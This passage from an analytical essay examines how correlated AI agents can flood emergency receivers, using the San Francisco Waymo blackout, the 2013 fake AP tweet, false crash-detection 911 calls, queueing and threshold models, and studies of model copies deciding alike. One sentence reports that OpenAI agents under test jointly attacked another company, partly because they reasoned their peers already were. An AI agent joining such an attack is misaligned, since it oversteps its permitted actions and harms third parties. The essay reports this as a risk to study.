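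The evacuation shows that unrequested help isn't bad in itself. Kendra concluded from it that a lot of disaster management "can't be commanded or controlled", though he and Wachtendorf add that some tasks need special skills and careful coordination. Luck also played a part. Day has said that people would have judged his decisions very differently if a boat had capsized. For AI agents, the most important difference may be that the harbor had a limited number of boats. A radio call to "any available boat" could bring about a hundred within the hour, but a similar call to personal agents could bring every agent in the country.

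### San Francisco in the dark

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark while several hundred of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as the law expects human drivers to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car that is ready to cross sends a request to a remote assistance center and waits for a person there to confirm that it is safe. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

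For the first few hours they worked in this one too. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level, answers slowed, and cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because of power outages at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area during those hours, an average of nearly two stops per car. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, also counted over 1,500 stalled cars. At the city supervisors' hearing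 on March 2, 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited 1,593 "stoppages", and a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area.

The figure also overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behavior. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two more that first responders had moved, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

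The city had trouble reaching Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, reports that 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. The 911 center was already busy, with 3,978 calls that day instead of the usual 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. That June, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

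Three Waymo cars directly obstructed the fire department. One stood in the way at the burning substation. Another stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire engine's route in Chinatown, and a dispatcher was still on hold about it 21 minutes after the city had first told the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Stalled Waymos also delayed city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes.

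The backlog cannot explain all three cases. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the requests surged, although the ambulance's delay fell within the hour when answers were slowest. Most of the additional 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The city says that its records were not made for measuring the effect of the cars, and that this effect is difficult to separate from the blackout's.

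### When every agent asks a human

No car acted recklessly that evening. A car at a dark intersection cannot be certain that other vehicles will stop for it. Asking a person takes a minute, and a wrong guess could kill someone, so for one car on an ordinary night, asking is plainly the better choice. It became harmful because several hundred cars with the same software met the same kind of intersection during the same few hours, and all of them asked the same few people for help.

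Asking a human is therefore itself a form of convergence. In Fritz and Mathewson's terms, it is a movement of messages toward the people whose attention is scarcest. This matters beyond robotaxis because checking with a person is a common safeguard for AI agents of all kinds. Since every agent has an owner, the safeguard scales well if each agent asks its own owner, but badly if they all ask one desk. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. The figure counts only staff on shift, though some reports describe it as Waymo's whole remote workforce.

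These 70 people served every city where Waymo operated, from centers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A surge in San Francisco could therefore delay answers to a car in Phoenix, much as sending too many crews to one emergency leaves other areas short of cover. There is no public evidence on whether this happened.

Cars waiting for remote staff also blocked streets, and dispatchers then had to wait for Waymo's hotline to get them moved. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The order in which staff answer requests then matters, because helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the one in front has moved. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* warns that a company that sorts such requests badly can suffer "spiraling delays" beyond what a staff shortage would cause, and that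 the jam may be difficult to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

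### How the queue grows

A simplified example, which is not a reconstruction of that evening, shows how simultaneous requests cause delays. If 1,500 requests arrived at once, with 70 operators free and each request taking exactly one minute, the operators would handle 1,470 requests in the first 21 minutes and then reach the last 30. The last car would wait 21 minutes for an operator, and the average wait would be about 10 minutes. Only 829 cars were in the area, so 1,500 requests could not have arrived at once. If each of the 829 had sent one request at the same moment, the last car would have waited 11 minutes.

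If the same 1,500 requests came evenly over an hour, almost nobody would wait. Seventy operators can answer 4,200 one-minute requests in an hour, so they would be busy only about 36% of the time. The long wait comes entirely from the timing, so a receiver that copes easily with a given number of independent callers may fail when the same number act on a shared cue.

Requests that arrive at random fall between these extremes. For a single operator, with random arrivals and handling times that vary in the standard way (an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives the average wait as

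W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average handling time and *ρ* is the share of the operator's capacity in use. As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The practical reason is that random arrivals come in clusters. An operator who is busy half the time clears each cluster during the next quiet spell. One who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any quiet spells, so each cluster joins what is left of the one before.

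A large team does much better, because a free operator can take any request. The table gives the average wait, calculated in a similar way, for requests that take one minute on average.

| Share of capacity in use | Wait with 1 operator | Wait with 70 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | practically none |
| 80% | 4 minutes | under 1 second |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 95% | 19 minutes | about 10 seconds |
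| 99% | 99 minutes | about 75 seconds |

The drawback of a large team is that its waiting times give little warning of overload. At 90% of capacity, they look fine. At 110%, 77 requests arrive each minute and the team answers 70, so the line grows by seven a minute. After an hour it holds 420 requests, and a new one waits six minutes. At 150%, a new request waits half an hour after the same time. San Francisco's evening fits this pattern, with several quiet hours followed by a backlog that led Waymo to suspend service within an hour.

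Real queues can be worse than the formula predicts because waiting creates more work. A stalled car that waits for help causes congestion, and other cars stuck in it then need help too. Callers who give up call again, as the agent in the chlorine city did when its 911 call dropped.

The numbers published for San Francisco don't explain the backlog, however. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a one-minute request, 70 operators could have answered them all in 100 minutes. That is only about 15% of their capacity over the 11-hour outage period that Waymo reported on. The requests may have come in a tight bunch, taken much longer than a minute, or included many repeats, and many of the operators may have been busy with other cars. Only Waymo has the figures that would settle this. All seven companies that a US senator questioned in 2026 refused to reveal how often their cars ask for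 help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### Can receivers scale up?

One objection to premise 1 is that AI agents mostly send data, and computer systems can grow to meet demand. A fire department can rent more server capacity for its map within minutes, and software can answer many phone calls at once, including some emergency calls. The objection is right, and premise 1 fails, where the receiver is a machine that only has to store or return information.

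Some human receivers can also add capacity if they have notice. On the day of the Watertown manhunt, an aide to Boston's mayor phoned the director of the city's help line at 6 a.m. to say officials were asking residents to stay indoors. The director brought in more staff, who answered 99% of the more than 3,000 calls about the request within 30 seconds. But they had warning, and the calls were spread out because residents woke up and got worried at different times. In the chlorine city, the agents place their calls within five minutes of the first bulletin. At Waymo, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service.

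Waymo's representatives told the city's supervisors that the company can add remote staff when demand rises, but would not say how many it had added since the blackout. The company can also now reduce demand by marking a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals so that they send fewer requests for help. An alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. Marking the region is probably a better remedy than hiring because it can take effect as quickly as requests surge, but it only works for problems someone has foreseen. After an earthquake, the cars might need help with cracked roads or fallen wires, and a blackout marker would not reduce those requests.

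Often only a receiver's intake is digital. A website can accept 22,000 offers of help in a minute, but a volunteer coordinator still has to find work for the people behind them. Software might filter out duplicates and plainly useless offers, which would save a good deal of time. If a thousand agents call 911 about the chlorine leak, software can answer every call, but the city still has the same number of ambulances, and a dispatcher must still pick out the few callers who can't breathe. If the software passes on every request without sorting, the delay moves from answering calls to sending ambulances.

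Roads and hospital beds are even harder to expand. Even if dispatchers had reached Waymo immediately, as a California law now requires, the car would still have blocked the ambulance until somebody moved it. A hospital can free a few beds by sending patients home early, but it cannot meet a thousand agents' requests for a bed.

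## Why one event reaches so many agents at once

Premise 2 is that one salient event reaches many agents that have the means to act. Few personal agents can do much in an emergency yet, but simpler automated systems have been able to act for years. Trading programs have sold shares on false news, and phones have called emergency services for skiers who had only fallen over. These systems did not use language models, so they are only an analogy for personal agents, but they show what happens when software acts on a signal that many copies can receive.

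### What makes an event salient to an agent

An event is salient to an agent if it enters the agent's input, the agent classifies it as urgent, and it bears on the agent's task. In the chlorine city, an agent that reads only its owner's email misses the fire department's warning until somebody forwards it. Another agent may read the warning and take it for a drill. A third, which sends a plumber's invoices, may recognize that the emergency is real but have no reason to act on it.

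More agents act on a warning when their tasks are broad. Suppose that 90% of the 100,000 agents read the warning and 90% of those class it as urgent, which leaves 81,000. If the leak bears on the tasks of only 1% of them, 810 agents act. If most owners have told their agents to look after the family and help others, the leak might bear on the tasks of 95%, and about 77,000 act. These percentages are invented, but they show that the wording of a standing instruction can change the size of the response almost a hundredfold.

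### Feeds, questions and sensors

News of an event can reach agents through shared feeds and alerts. If a fire department's system pushes out a warning, every subscribed agent receives it in the same second. If the agents check a web page once a minute, each at a different moment, they find the warning over the course of a minute. Either way, any mistake the publisher makes reaches all of them, and so does the correction.

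Agents also learn of an event when their owners ask about it. This is slower, because people look at their phones at different times, but it reaches agents that were not monitoring any feed. It can also multiply the response, since an agent asked about one missing relative can call every hospital.

Agents with sensors can detect the same event directly, without receiving a message, so a publisher can't correct their mistakes by posting a retraction. In San Francisco's blackout, each Waymo car detected the dark traffic signals for itself. On a much smaller scale, two iPhones in Vail, Colorado, called 911 at the same time in December 2022 because their owners were in the same car crash.

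An earthquake would reach agents by all three routes within minutes. It would shake the sensors, set off an official alert, and prompt worried people to ask questions. An agent that failed to recognize that these signals came from one event might respond to it three times.

### Why a small rise can bring a total response

A *response threshold* is the signal level above which an agent acts. Suppose each agent in the city scores a bulletin's urgency from 0 to 100, and all of them give the same bulletin the same score. The table shows how many agents out of 100,000 act under three ways of setting their thresholds.

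| Urgency score | All thresholds at 50 | Thresholds spread evenly from 45 to 55 | Thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 49 | 0 | 40,000 | 49,000 |
| 51 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 51,000 |
| 60 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

If all the agents have the same threshold, somewhere between 49 and 51, none respond at a score of 49 and all respond at 51. The same rise adds 20,000 agents if their thresholds differ a little and 2,000 if they differ a lot. A single word in the bulletin, such as "toxic", could raise the score by two points. Copies of one model may well have nearly identical thresholds, but that needs separate evidence.

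Varied thresholds make the response more gradual, but it can still be large. At a score of 20, the widely spread thresholds produce 20,000 responses to an event that agents with identical thresholds would ignore, enough to make a call center with room for 100 extra calls fail.

Varied thresholds work better in insect colonies because the insects reduce the stimulus by responding to it. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) modeled how a colony divides its labor when each insect has a fixed threshold for each task. Insects with low thresholds start working at a lower stimulus than the others. If they keep up with the task, the stimulus never rises far enough to bring in the rest, so the colony gets roughly the number of workers it needs without anyone assigning them.

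Honeybees provide experimental support. Workers cool an overheated nest by fanning their wings, and the temperature at which a worker starts depends partly on her genes. Since a queen mates with many males, a normal colony's workers have different fathers and different thresholds. Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Honey bee nest thermoregulation*, compared these colonies with ones whose workers all shared a father. The temperature around the brood tended to be steadier in the mixed colonies. They suggest that varied thresholds prevent the colony from overreacting. If all the workers started fanning at the same temperature, they could overcool the nest and then all stop together. In a mixed colony, a few start early and others join only if the nest keeps warming. Simulations by Graham, Myerscough and Jones, in *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*,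 produced similar patterns.

The analogy with AI agents is limited because a bee feels the temperature that she and the others are changing, while a bulletin about a chlorine leak reads the same after 50 trucks have arrived as before. News coverage may even grow as the response grows. Giving agents different thresholds would therefore produce the gradual rise in the table, but the agents would not correct their response as the bees do unless somebody also kept telling them how much help was still needed.

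### When agents can see one another act

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold differently, as the number or share of other people who must act before that person does. His model therefore describes herding, whereas the table describes agents that respond to a signal without seeing one another.

Granovetter's main illustration is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

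In general, if *r(t)* is the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when the people who have already joined are exactly those whose thresholds have been met.

Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, hardly anybody starts rioting, so hardly anybody follows. As the spread widens while the average stays at 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

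Varied thresholds smooth agents' response to an outside signal, but they can start a chain reaction among agents that watch one another, because a few will act first. A developer who varied agents' thresholds to prevent a sudden rush to a relief fund might make a rush more likely if the fund's page showed how many others had already given. This follows from the mathematics of the two models, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents in an emergency.

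### The false tweet of April 2013

On April 23, 2013, at 1:07 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes (Reuters, *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet*, 2013), erasing $136.5 billion of its value. By 1:12 p.m. the Associated Press (2013) had announced that the tweet was false, and prices quickly recovered.

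*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reports that the selling began with a program that searched news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". The tweet met all three conditions for salience because it came through a feed the program read, its words matched the program's test for urgency, and bad news from Washington was relevant to the program's task of trading shares.

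It is less clear how many programs reacted to the tweet itself. Traders and programmers told Rogow that the first seller could have been a fairly small firm, and regulators had not identified it two weeks later. Its sales could have set off other programs that follow prices and never read the news. In that case, the fall was closer to Granovetter's riot, with the keyword program acting first. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* cautions that cause and effect are hard to establish because the event was so fast and the programs are secret. The episode is good evidence that a false signal can move a whole market in minutes, but weaker evidence that many programs interpreted the signal in the same way.

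Some programs did not join the selling. They checked the tweet against dozens of other variables, including where it was posted, whether other verified sources confirmed it, and whether similar tweets were appearing. When nothing confirmed the report, automatic kill switches stopped them from trading.

Regulators responded slowly. Circuit breakers, designed to dampen extreme swings in single stocks, had been introduced in response to a crash in May 2010, and a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to know whether the tweet had triggered any. Miedema reports in *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* that the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, said the incident made a long-planned paper on automated trading more urgent. The CFTC (2013) published that paper in September. It discussed risks and possible safeguards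 but imposed no rules.

### Phones that call for help

Apple introduced crash detection in 2022, on the iPhone 14 and new watches. According to the Colorado Sun (2022), the phone combines readings from its motion sensors, GPS, barometer and microphone to recognize a severe car crash. It then sounds an alarm and counts down for 20 seconds. If the owner doesn't cancel, it calls 911 and plays a recorded message with the location.

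During one December weekend, the 911 center in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash calls from Apple devices at the county's four ski areas. None involved an emergency. Skiers stop suddenly and fall often, and many did not hear or feel the alarm through their winter clothes. Eastman reports in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* that the center's monthly total rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January. Two call takers had to look into every call, and ski patrollers went to the location if the call takers couldn't reach the owner.

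These phones made the same mistake at ski areas in different countries. A fire department in the mountains of Nagano, Japan, received 919 emergency calls between December 16 and January 23, and 134 were false, mostly because of crash detection, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection false positives are now a problem in Japan*. In Cook County, Minnesota, the one dispatcher on duty is also responsible for the jail's inmates. False calls there had taken nearly 30 hours of staff time, according to an official quoted in Fox Business's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

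A phone with crash detection just about fits the definition of an AI agent used here. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the false emergency calls from skiers' phones because the feature uses algorithms trained on real-world data (*Apple Crash Detection Triggers False Alarms, Disrupts Minnesota Emergency Services*, 2023). The phones shared a rule that misclassified falls as car crashes. But the skiers fell one at a time, so each phone responded to a separate event and the calls came in a steady stream rather than a sudden surge.

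Roller coasters come closer to a single event, since everyone on the train goes through the same drops and stops. Between September 18 and October 9, 2022, an emergency center in Ohio received 12 calls from iPhones on one coaster (*WCPO*, 2022). That is few for three weeks, but that iPhone model had just gone on sale, and most riders probably didn't have one.

A much larger surge of false calls came from a shortcut on many Android phones that calls the emergency number when the power button is pressed five times. In early 2023, after an update to Android, phones began making these calls from pockets and handbags without their owners' knowledge. *The False Call Mystery* (2023), by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), reports that Sweden had about 10,000 extra false calls a week. False calls in Austria rose by 500% in May, and the Canadian centers surveyed had 54.6% more that month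 than a year earlier. In the United States, some centers reported up to 30% more calls of all kinds in May and June, according to NENA's *Update on Android Emergency SOS Feature & Accidental 9-1-1 Calls*.

Silent calls take longer to handle than their length suggests, because call takers have to treat each one as a possible emergency in case the caller can't speak. *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023) explains that they may send police if they can't confirm that the call was an accident. In the BBC's *Police warn Android phone users over 999 call feature*, Devon and Cornwall Police in England reported receiving 169 silent calls in 19 hours on one Sunday and said that each took 20 minutes to deal with. That is about 56 hours of work, or three people working for the full 19 hours. EENA calculates that Sweden would need more than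 80 full-time call takers for the extra calls alone if each call there also took 20 minutes.

A 2016 law in India required phones to have a panic button, mainly to protect women from violence. Manufacturers did not make a separate phone for India, and the feature spread worldwide. An AI company could similarly add emergency calling for one country or one group of users, then release it to everyone in a single update.

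### What the phone makers changed

Samsung changed its phones so that five presses bring up a prompt to call the emergency number instead of placing the call. It released the update for most devices by the end of June 2023, but mobile operators in each country had to schedule its delivery, which took months. By September, EENA considered the problem largely resolved worldwide. The Associated Press, by contrast, took five minutes to correct its tweet, because one message could reach everyone who had seen the first.

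The prompt again requires a person to act between the trigger and the call, which is a problem in some emergencies. Someone hiding from an attacker may be able to press a button in a pocket but not look at the screen. EENA says the change kept the emergency function while reducing false calls, but it gives no figures on people who needed help and failed to complete the call.

The effect of Apple's changes is harder to judge. The company told Summit County's sheriff in the fall of 2022 that an update would reduce the calls, but the sheriff saw no change by late December. A company representative later visited the county's dispatch center. Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists "Crash Detection optimisations" but gives no details. Calls rose through January, but the early changes may still have helped, since more people were skiing by then and more of them may have owned the new phone.

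Dispatchers adapted too. The director of the Summit County center said the constant alerts were desensitizing the staff. In neighboring Grand County, dispatchers often screened the automated calls and did not call back unless something else suggested trouble. This higher threshold for responding saves time, but it means that other people's false alarms could lead dispatchers to miss a skier who really is unconscious.

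### Attention is a poor guide to need

An event can be salient to an agent without being real, important or short of help. The reported explosions at the White House drew attention but never happened. The skiers' falls were real but too minor for a 911 call. The attack on the World Trade Center was real and important, but it drew more blood donors and ambulances than the injured needed.

Need can also go unnoticed. A district that has lost power and phone service may send fewer reports than a lightly damaged one beside it. Agents that go where the most reports come from would then go to the wrong district.

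Counting reports becomes even less reliable when agents pass them on. The cautious traders of 2013 looked for clusters of similar tweets as a sign that the news was true. If 1,000 agents repost one false bulletin about the chlorine store, an agent using the same test would find 1,000 apparent confirmations. Checking for independent sources would help, but it could also cause agents to act at the same time, for example if they all wait for a second news organization to confirm a leak.

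More capable models may be better at judging whether an emergency is real and needs a response. A capable agent might have doubted a report of explosions that no other news organization carried, and one that knew its owner was skiing might have recognized an ordinary fall. Such improvements could prevent much of the harm from false and trivial signals, so the 2013 and 2022 cases should not be taken as forecasts of what current models would do.

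Too many agents can also respond when the need is real. Suppose the city's volunteer line asks for 50 pickup trucks, and each agent correctly concludes that the request is genuine and that its owner's truck would be suitable. If only 50 agents have reached that conclusion, all of them should offer a truck, but if 100,000 have, only one in 2,000 should. The bulletin is identical in both cases, so even a very intelligent agent cannot tell from it how many others have reached the same conclusion.

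An agent could estimate the number of agents from the city's population and the popularity of personal agents, then offer its truck with a probability that should bring the 50 trucks needed. But if every agent guessed 10,000 when the true number was 100,000, each would offer with a probability of 0.5%, and about 500 trucks would come. If they all guessed a million, about five would come. An agent could also check the volunteer line's current count of offers to see how many trucks were still needed, but every other agent that checked in the same second would see the same number.

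## Why copies of a model tend to decide alike

Premise 3 is that agents built on the same or similar models decide alike. Two agents that look up the same count of offered trucks could still act differently. One might add its owner's truck while the other decides that 50 will soon be enough. In experiments, copies of one model often decide alike, though how often depends on the model, the task and what each copy knows. Among 100,000 agents, even a similarity too slight to notice in a small test can turn a steady, low rate of calls into occasional large surges.

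### Three sources of likeness

Agents can act alike because they have the same weights. Two instances of a model that receive the same text assign the same probabilities to each possible next word. They therefore share any habits the model learned in training, such as treating the word "toxic" as a sign of urgency or phoning before checking a website.

Agents can also act alike because they receive the same cue. After an evacuation order, two unrelated models, or two people, might go to the same hotel's booking page.

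Agents can also influence one another, which leads to herding. Here the agents produce the cue themselves, so it grows as they act on it.

OpenAI agents under test jointly attacked another company, and some of them reasoned that their peers were already doing so. After the incident, Anderson distinguished between agents influencing one another and agents responding to the same cues. Observers can seldom tell the two apart from behavior alone, because an agent that seems to follow its peers may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

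Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the effect of weights from the effect of a shared environment. They take the part of an agent's behavior that the facts of the case don't explain, and divide its variance into three amounts: *F*, which comes from the model family, *E*, which comes from the environment that all agents share, and *I*, which is individual noise. The correlation between two agents is then

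same family: (F + E) / (F + E + I)

different families: E / (F + E + I)

Suppose *F* makes up 40% of the variance, *E* 20% and *I* 40%. Two copies of one model then have a correlation of 0.6, and two agents from different families have a correlation of 0.2. A city that mixed many model families could bring the average correlation down towards 0.2 but no further. An alarming bulletin that every agent reads would increase *E*, so mixing models would help least when a shared cue is strongest.

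This formula leaves out influence between agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, include it as a multiplier that grows as agents defer more to their peers. The multiplier increases both the average response and the part of the risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. If agents defer more under stress, their behavior can become correlated even without a shared shock. These results are theoretical, and the numbers in the paper's examples are only illustrative.

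### How a small correlation changes the total

Let *N* agents each respond to an event with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between the responses of any two of them. If *r* is 0, knowing what one agent did says nothing about another. If *r* is 1, all of them respond or none does. The number of responses has

mean = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

One agent's decision has a variance of p(1 − p), so the total for *N* independent agents has a variance of N × p(1 − p). Correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *N*, even a tiny *r* can add more variance than the independent decisions do in a large population.

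In the chlorine city, *N* is 100,000. If *p* is 0.001, the mean is 100 calls whatever *r* is. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures typical distance from the mean and is about 10 calls if *r* is 0. If *r* is 0.01, the term in brackets is about 1,001 and the standard deviation rises to about 316 calls.

A correlation as small as 0.01 matters more for a rare act than for a common one. If each agent has a 0.1% chance (p) of calling and the correlation between agents (r) is 0.01, then once one agent has called, the chance that any particular other agent also calls is p + r(1 − p). That is about 1.1%, or eleven times the usual chance.

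The standard deviation gives the spread of the total but not the shape of its distribution. A common way to model that shape is the *beta-binomial model*, which draws one probability of responding for each event from a beta distribution and then has every agent decide independently with that probability. This is a reasonable description of copies of one AI model, since the wording of a bulletin could set the same probability for all of them and chance could decide which ones call. The beta distribution's two parameters are p(1 − r)/r and (1 − p)(1 − r)/r, here 0.099 and 98.901. The table shows how often each number of calls would arrive.

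| Calls from 100,000 agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | practically never | 50% |
| 1 to 100 | 53% | 32% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 47% | 15% |
| More than 1,000 | practically never | 2.4% |

When *r* is 0.01, about one emergency in 175 brings more than 2,000 calls. A center with capacity for 130 extra calls would run out of room in about one emergency in seven, although that capacity is nearly always enough when agents act independently.

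Other distributions of calls also have a mean of 100 and an *r* of 0.01. For example, agents might make no calls in ten emergencies out of eleven and about 1,100 in the eleventh. A center that planned from the table would then prepare for the wrong number of calls.

Adding agents does not make the total more predictable when their decisions are correlated. If agents decided independently, the standard deviation would fall from 10% of the mean in a city with 100,000 agents to about 3% in a city with a million. With *r* at 0.01, it would be just over three times the mean in both cities. Ross and colleagues call this remaining variation a floor because adding agents cannot remove it. Using several models with unrelated behavior lowers the floor, but slowly. If four such models each supplied a quarter of the agents in the smaller city, and copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.01, the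 standard deviation would fall from 316 to 158.

### Why tests of single agents miss this

Developers usually test how often a model does something, which estimates *p*. The mean number of calls depends on *p* but not on the correlation *r*, so a test that reports only an average cannot reveal *r*.

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 different emergency bulletins and shows each to 100 copies of a model, and 100 of the 100,000 runs end in a call to 911. With one model, the calls might be scattered over about 95 bulletins, with seldom more than one call per bulletin. With another, all 100 calls might come from the copies shown a single bulletin. The average call rate is 0.1% in both cases, but if 100,000 copies read the same bulletin, only the second model could produce 100,000 calls. If the developer ran each bulletin only once, the two models would be almost impossible to tell apart.

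The problem is also hard to see in small groups. The correlation of 0.01 makes the city's standard deviation 32 times as large, but it would raise the standard deviation for a group of 16 agents by only 7%.

The example also shows that identical weights alone don't make *r* high. If every copy had the same small chance of calling, whatever the bulletin, the copies would decide independently of one another. Their decisions become correlated when that chance varies from one event to the next for all copies together.

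### When copies read the same cue

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) measured how correlated the choices of copies of a model were in a repeated game. In each round, eleven agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent sees which side won in recent rounds but not what the others are choosing now. Some agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

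If the stronger copies all try to exploit the same pattern in the weaker agents' choices, and each copy reads the pattern correctly with probability *q*, the correlation between any two copies' decisions is (2q − 1)². The correlation rises as the copies get better at reading the pattern, from 0 when they guess at random to 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%.

The measured correlation was close to this formula. A single Gemini Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage over the weaker agents. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker model. However, Chong and colleagues got much the same pattern from a shared rule that ignored the crowd, so the copies may have acted alike out of habit rather than because they reached the same insight. The study is a pilot with one pair of models, so its numbers are rough.

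People seem to be better than copies of a language model at making different choices when they are rewarded for it. Chong and colleagues report that Ballestero and colleagues paired each of 16 language models with a copy of itself in two-player games. When the game rewarded different choices, the copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

Different models can also decide alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. These remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average scores on general capability tests. Whether the two models came from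 the same company made no detectable difference.

That result weakens the idea that buying agents from several companies would keep them from acting alike. But it compares different models, not copies of one model, and the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness that would make agents differ if each acted only once.

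Some evidence suggests that copies of a model can decide differently. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund, where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. The language-model investors held differing beliefs, which weakened their coordination. Simpler programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well.

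Acting alike does no harm by itself. If 100,000 agents in the chlorine city all told their owners to close the windows, nobody would have to take a call. Ross and colleagues ran simulated markets with copies of one model at a time. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then added commentary to every agent's prompt, falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average error grew to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

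### When agents follow one another

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied how agents influence each other in a very simple setting. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, neither better than the other. One at a time, agents see a list of all the others' current opinions and choose again. They aren't asked to agree or rewarded for agreeing.

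In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. Those on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first option roughly followed one curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents that favor the first option minus the share that favor the second, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. If 80% of the others favor the first option, *m* is 0.6. When *β* is 1, an agent then picks that option 77% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink towards an even split. When *β* is 3.5, the agent picks it about 98% of the time, and the majority grows until nearly everyone agrees.

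For most models, *β* falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *β* was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces the curve and attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognized a strong majority in a group of any size, but had trouble detecting a slight one in a long list. If this explanation is right, the limit might disappear where agents see a total instead of a list, such as when a relief fund displays "61% of donors chose this appeal."

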